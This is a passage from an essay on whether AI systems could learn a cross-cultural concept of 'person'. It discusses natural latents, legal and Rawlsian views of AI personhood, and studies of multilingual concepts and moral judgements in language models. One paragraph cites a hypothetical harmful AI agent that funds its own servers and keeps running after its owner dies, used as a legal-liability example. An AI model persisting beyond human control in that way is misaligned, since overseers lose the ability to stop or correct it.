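In a second imaginary village, relatives start greeting an infant after its first smile, whether or not it has a name. Half of the infants have smiled, and these are no more likely than the others to have names. A learner that applies the first village's rule here will predict whether relatives greet an infant no better than chance.

An AI learner might find a shared referent even though the rule from one village does not carry over to the other. In both villages, relatives greet some infants and ignore others. The learner could form the concept of an infant whom relatives treat as one of themselves, then find out what qualifies an infant for that treatment in each village, much as ethnographers do. Such a concept would fit the account of "person" as a status term.

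An AI learner could find a shared referent through how communities treat persons only if that treatment is similar enough to recognise. If two communities' treatment of persons had nothing in common, there would be no shared pattern of conduct for a single latent variable to explain. The consequences of being a person differed widely between the Netsilik and the Tallensi.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent is natural over data pooled from several sources, and remains so when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural in each source. To test for such a latent, a researcher could pool records from both villages and vary the share from each. As the second village's share grew, the concept of having a name would explain less of the relatives' conduct, but the concept of being treated as a relative might continue to explain it.

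People in both villages could understand a concept that passed the test, but their words for "person" might not both refer to it. The second village might use its word for anyone who can speak, for example. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. An AI learner seems more likely to find shared referents for words about minds than for words about standing, since people in five countries separated thought from sensation in similar ways, and hungry babies cry whatever the local rule about names.

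### Whether there is anything to find

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, both those an entity owes others and those they owe it. The entity must also be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to account. They think it is a mistake to look for an essence of personhood. They write that personhood "has never been discovered" and that societies have made and remade it to deal with new circumstances.

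Leibo and colleagues model an entity's own obligations on maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. They propose that a court could similarly seize the funds of a harmful AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. For obligations towards an entity, they cite the Whanganui settlement and imagine a family that consults an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries until her great-grandchildren regard it as an ancestor.

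Leibo and colleagues disagree with the natural abstraction hypothesis less than they appear to. People in the imaginary village created the status of having a name, but an outsider could still discover who had it. Leibo and colleagues also say that no concept has ever been discovered, which would apply to temperature as much as to personhood. Wentworth and Lorell could accept that physicists invented the concept of temperature and add that, given how gases behave, few other concepts would have worked. The disagreement depends mainly on whether social life everywhere puts similar pressure on people to treat some beings as persons. Leibo and colleagues expect societies to assemble different bundles for different purposes, and the variety of legal persons supports that expectation.

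Leibo and colleagues' view is less satisfactory when applied to people whom a society has excluded. They recommend taking the bundle apart case by case, for example "sanctionability without suffrage". American courts had already separated duties from rights for the enslaved woman Amy, and slaveholders found the arrangement useful. Because Leibo and colleagues regard calls for moral recognition as political demands, they can say that her society ought to have recognised obligations towards her, but not that it overlooked a fact about who was a person.

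In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) treat personhood as a moral status that a being has because of its capacities. They start from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, in which a person is a being with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, although many philosophers base the moral status of AI systems on it. On their view, an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person and make valid claims of its own.

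Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that current AI systems have the two powers in Rawls's conception of the person, or that future ones will develop them unless developers deliberately build them in. If developers do, they see four possible responses: people could add sentience to the conception, abandon it, give artificial persons the same rights as human beings, or accept them as persons while rethinking what each kind owes the other. They tentatively favour the last, because an AI system would differ from a human being in what counts as its survival and in its reasons for cooperating.

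This gives an AI learner something definite to look for, since a sense of justice shows in how someone argues and keeps agreements. But Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share in politics despite their deeper disagreements, not a summary of what the world's languages mean by "person". His conception leaves out the Whanganui River and gives no reason to deny full personhood to the wise Tallensi councillor who had no surviving sons. A learner that could identify every being with the two moral powers would therefore still misunderstand what the Tallensi elders mean by "person".

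### What language models share across languages

Language models seem to share some concepts across languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) copied a model's internal activity from one translation task into another. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. The model translated better when they replaced its activity for a concept with the average across several languages.

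Grammar gives similar results. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found features inside two language models that represented number, gender and tense across many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers that identified the grammatical concepts fell almost to chance. One of the two models was trained mostly on English.

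These are good reasons to think that a model can connect the word for "dog" or the past tense in one language with its equivalent in another. They are weak evidence that it could find a shared referent for "person", because people who translate "someone" the same way still disagree about whether an embryo is someone. Wentworth and Lorell also warn against applying their theory directly to language models.

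Moral judgements are closer to the question of standing. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave moral dilemmas to 13 openly available models in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with the majority judgements of people who had answered in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were:

| Language | Agreement with its own speakers |
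|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models' reasoning varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues found that explanations from the model with the best overall score appealed mainly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where they appealed mainly to duty. The values that predicted this model's decisions seldom matched those of the corresponding human community. However, another language model did most of the classifying of these explanations, and a human expert checked only 40, in English and Hindi.

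*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) found no comparable gap between languages. It compared 19 models' answers to dilemmas about whom to save, in more than 100 languages, with 40 million human answers. Most models' answers did not match people's closely, but the match was about as close in languages with little online text as in those with a lot. So a model's disadvantage in Hindi may depend on the task.

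*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested AI models' judgements about which beings count. On a questionnaire that measures bias against animals, models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, compared with an average of about 3.6 for 1,122 Americans, so most seemed less biased. But when choosing whom to save from a disease, they favoured humans over animals more strongly than human adults did. They also gave more weight than people did to a being's cognitive ability. The models' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to their choices, much as the Tibetan monastics' answers about the self were a poor guide to their fear of death. The human questionnaire scores came only from Americans, so they can't show whose view of animals the models had learned.

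None of these tests involved asking models in different languages whether a newborn, an ancestor or a river is a person, and comparing their answers with those of people who live with the relevant rule.

### How skewed data can imitate agreement

In *Culture in the Code* (2026), the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder argues that AI datasets treat persons as bounded individuals and contain no relational ideas of the person. The main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose "person" category had 2,833 subcategories, some of them insulting. The claim is too strong for language models, whose training text can include ethnography. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) reports that when the older chatbot GPT-3.5 was asked which views of reality would reject its definition of a human, it listed several, including religious ones.

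A model that has information about other conceptions of the person won't necessarily use them. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that stories written by language models defined African characters by family sacrifice and communal duty, and white characters by their own projects. The paper argues that the stories portray African life from a Western individualist standpoint, as either deficient or charming, and doesn't treat the pattern as evidence that the models understood African ideas of the person.

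English dominates the training data, which can make agreement look greater than it is. Suppose that 99 per cent of the records from the two imaginary villages come from the one with the naming rule. A system that applies this rule everywhere will mispredict relatives' conduct 10 per cent of the time in that village and 50 per cent of the time in the other. Its overall error rate will be 10.4 per cent, barely worse than the 10 per cent it would have if both villages followed the rule. With equal numbers of records from each village, it would be 30 per cent.

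Skewed data may also cause a model to understate differences between cultures. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the survey and 0.008 in GPT-2 Large's answers, so someone who relied on those answers would conclude that countries largely agreed. The answers also made the practice seem more acceptable than people had rated it. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, but the multilingual models in the study were not clearly better.

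Several models do not provide independent evidence if they have learned from much the same text. Farid and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. They traced more than 26,000 responses to training data and found that only about 3 per cent of the wording was copied, and that the related documents differed considerably between languages. But a model can learn an assumption without copying a sentence, and documents in different languages may be translations or imitations of one another.

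Even accurate accounts of other peoples can introduce a common concept that those peoples don't have. A model that has read Hallowell in English could easily infer that the Ojibwe have one category for thunderbirds and human beings, although Mary Black found no such category.
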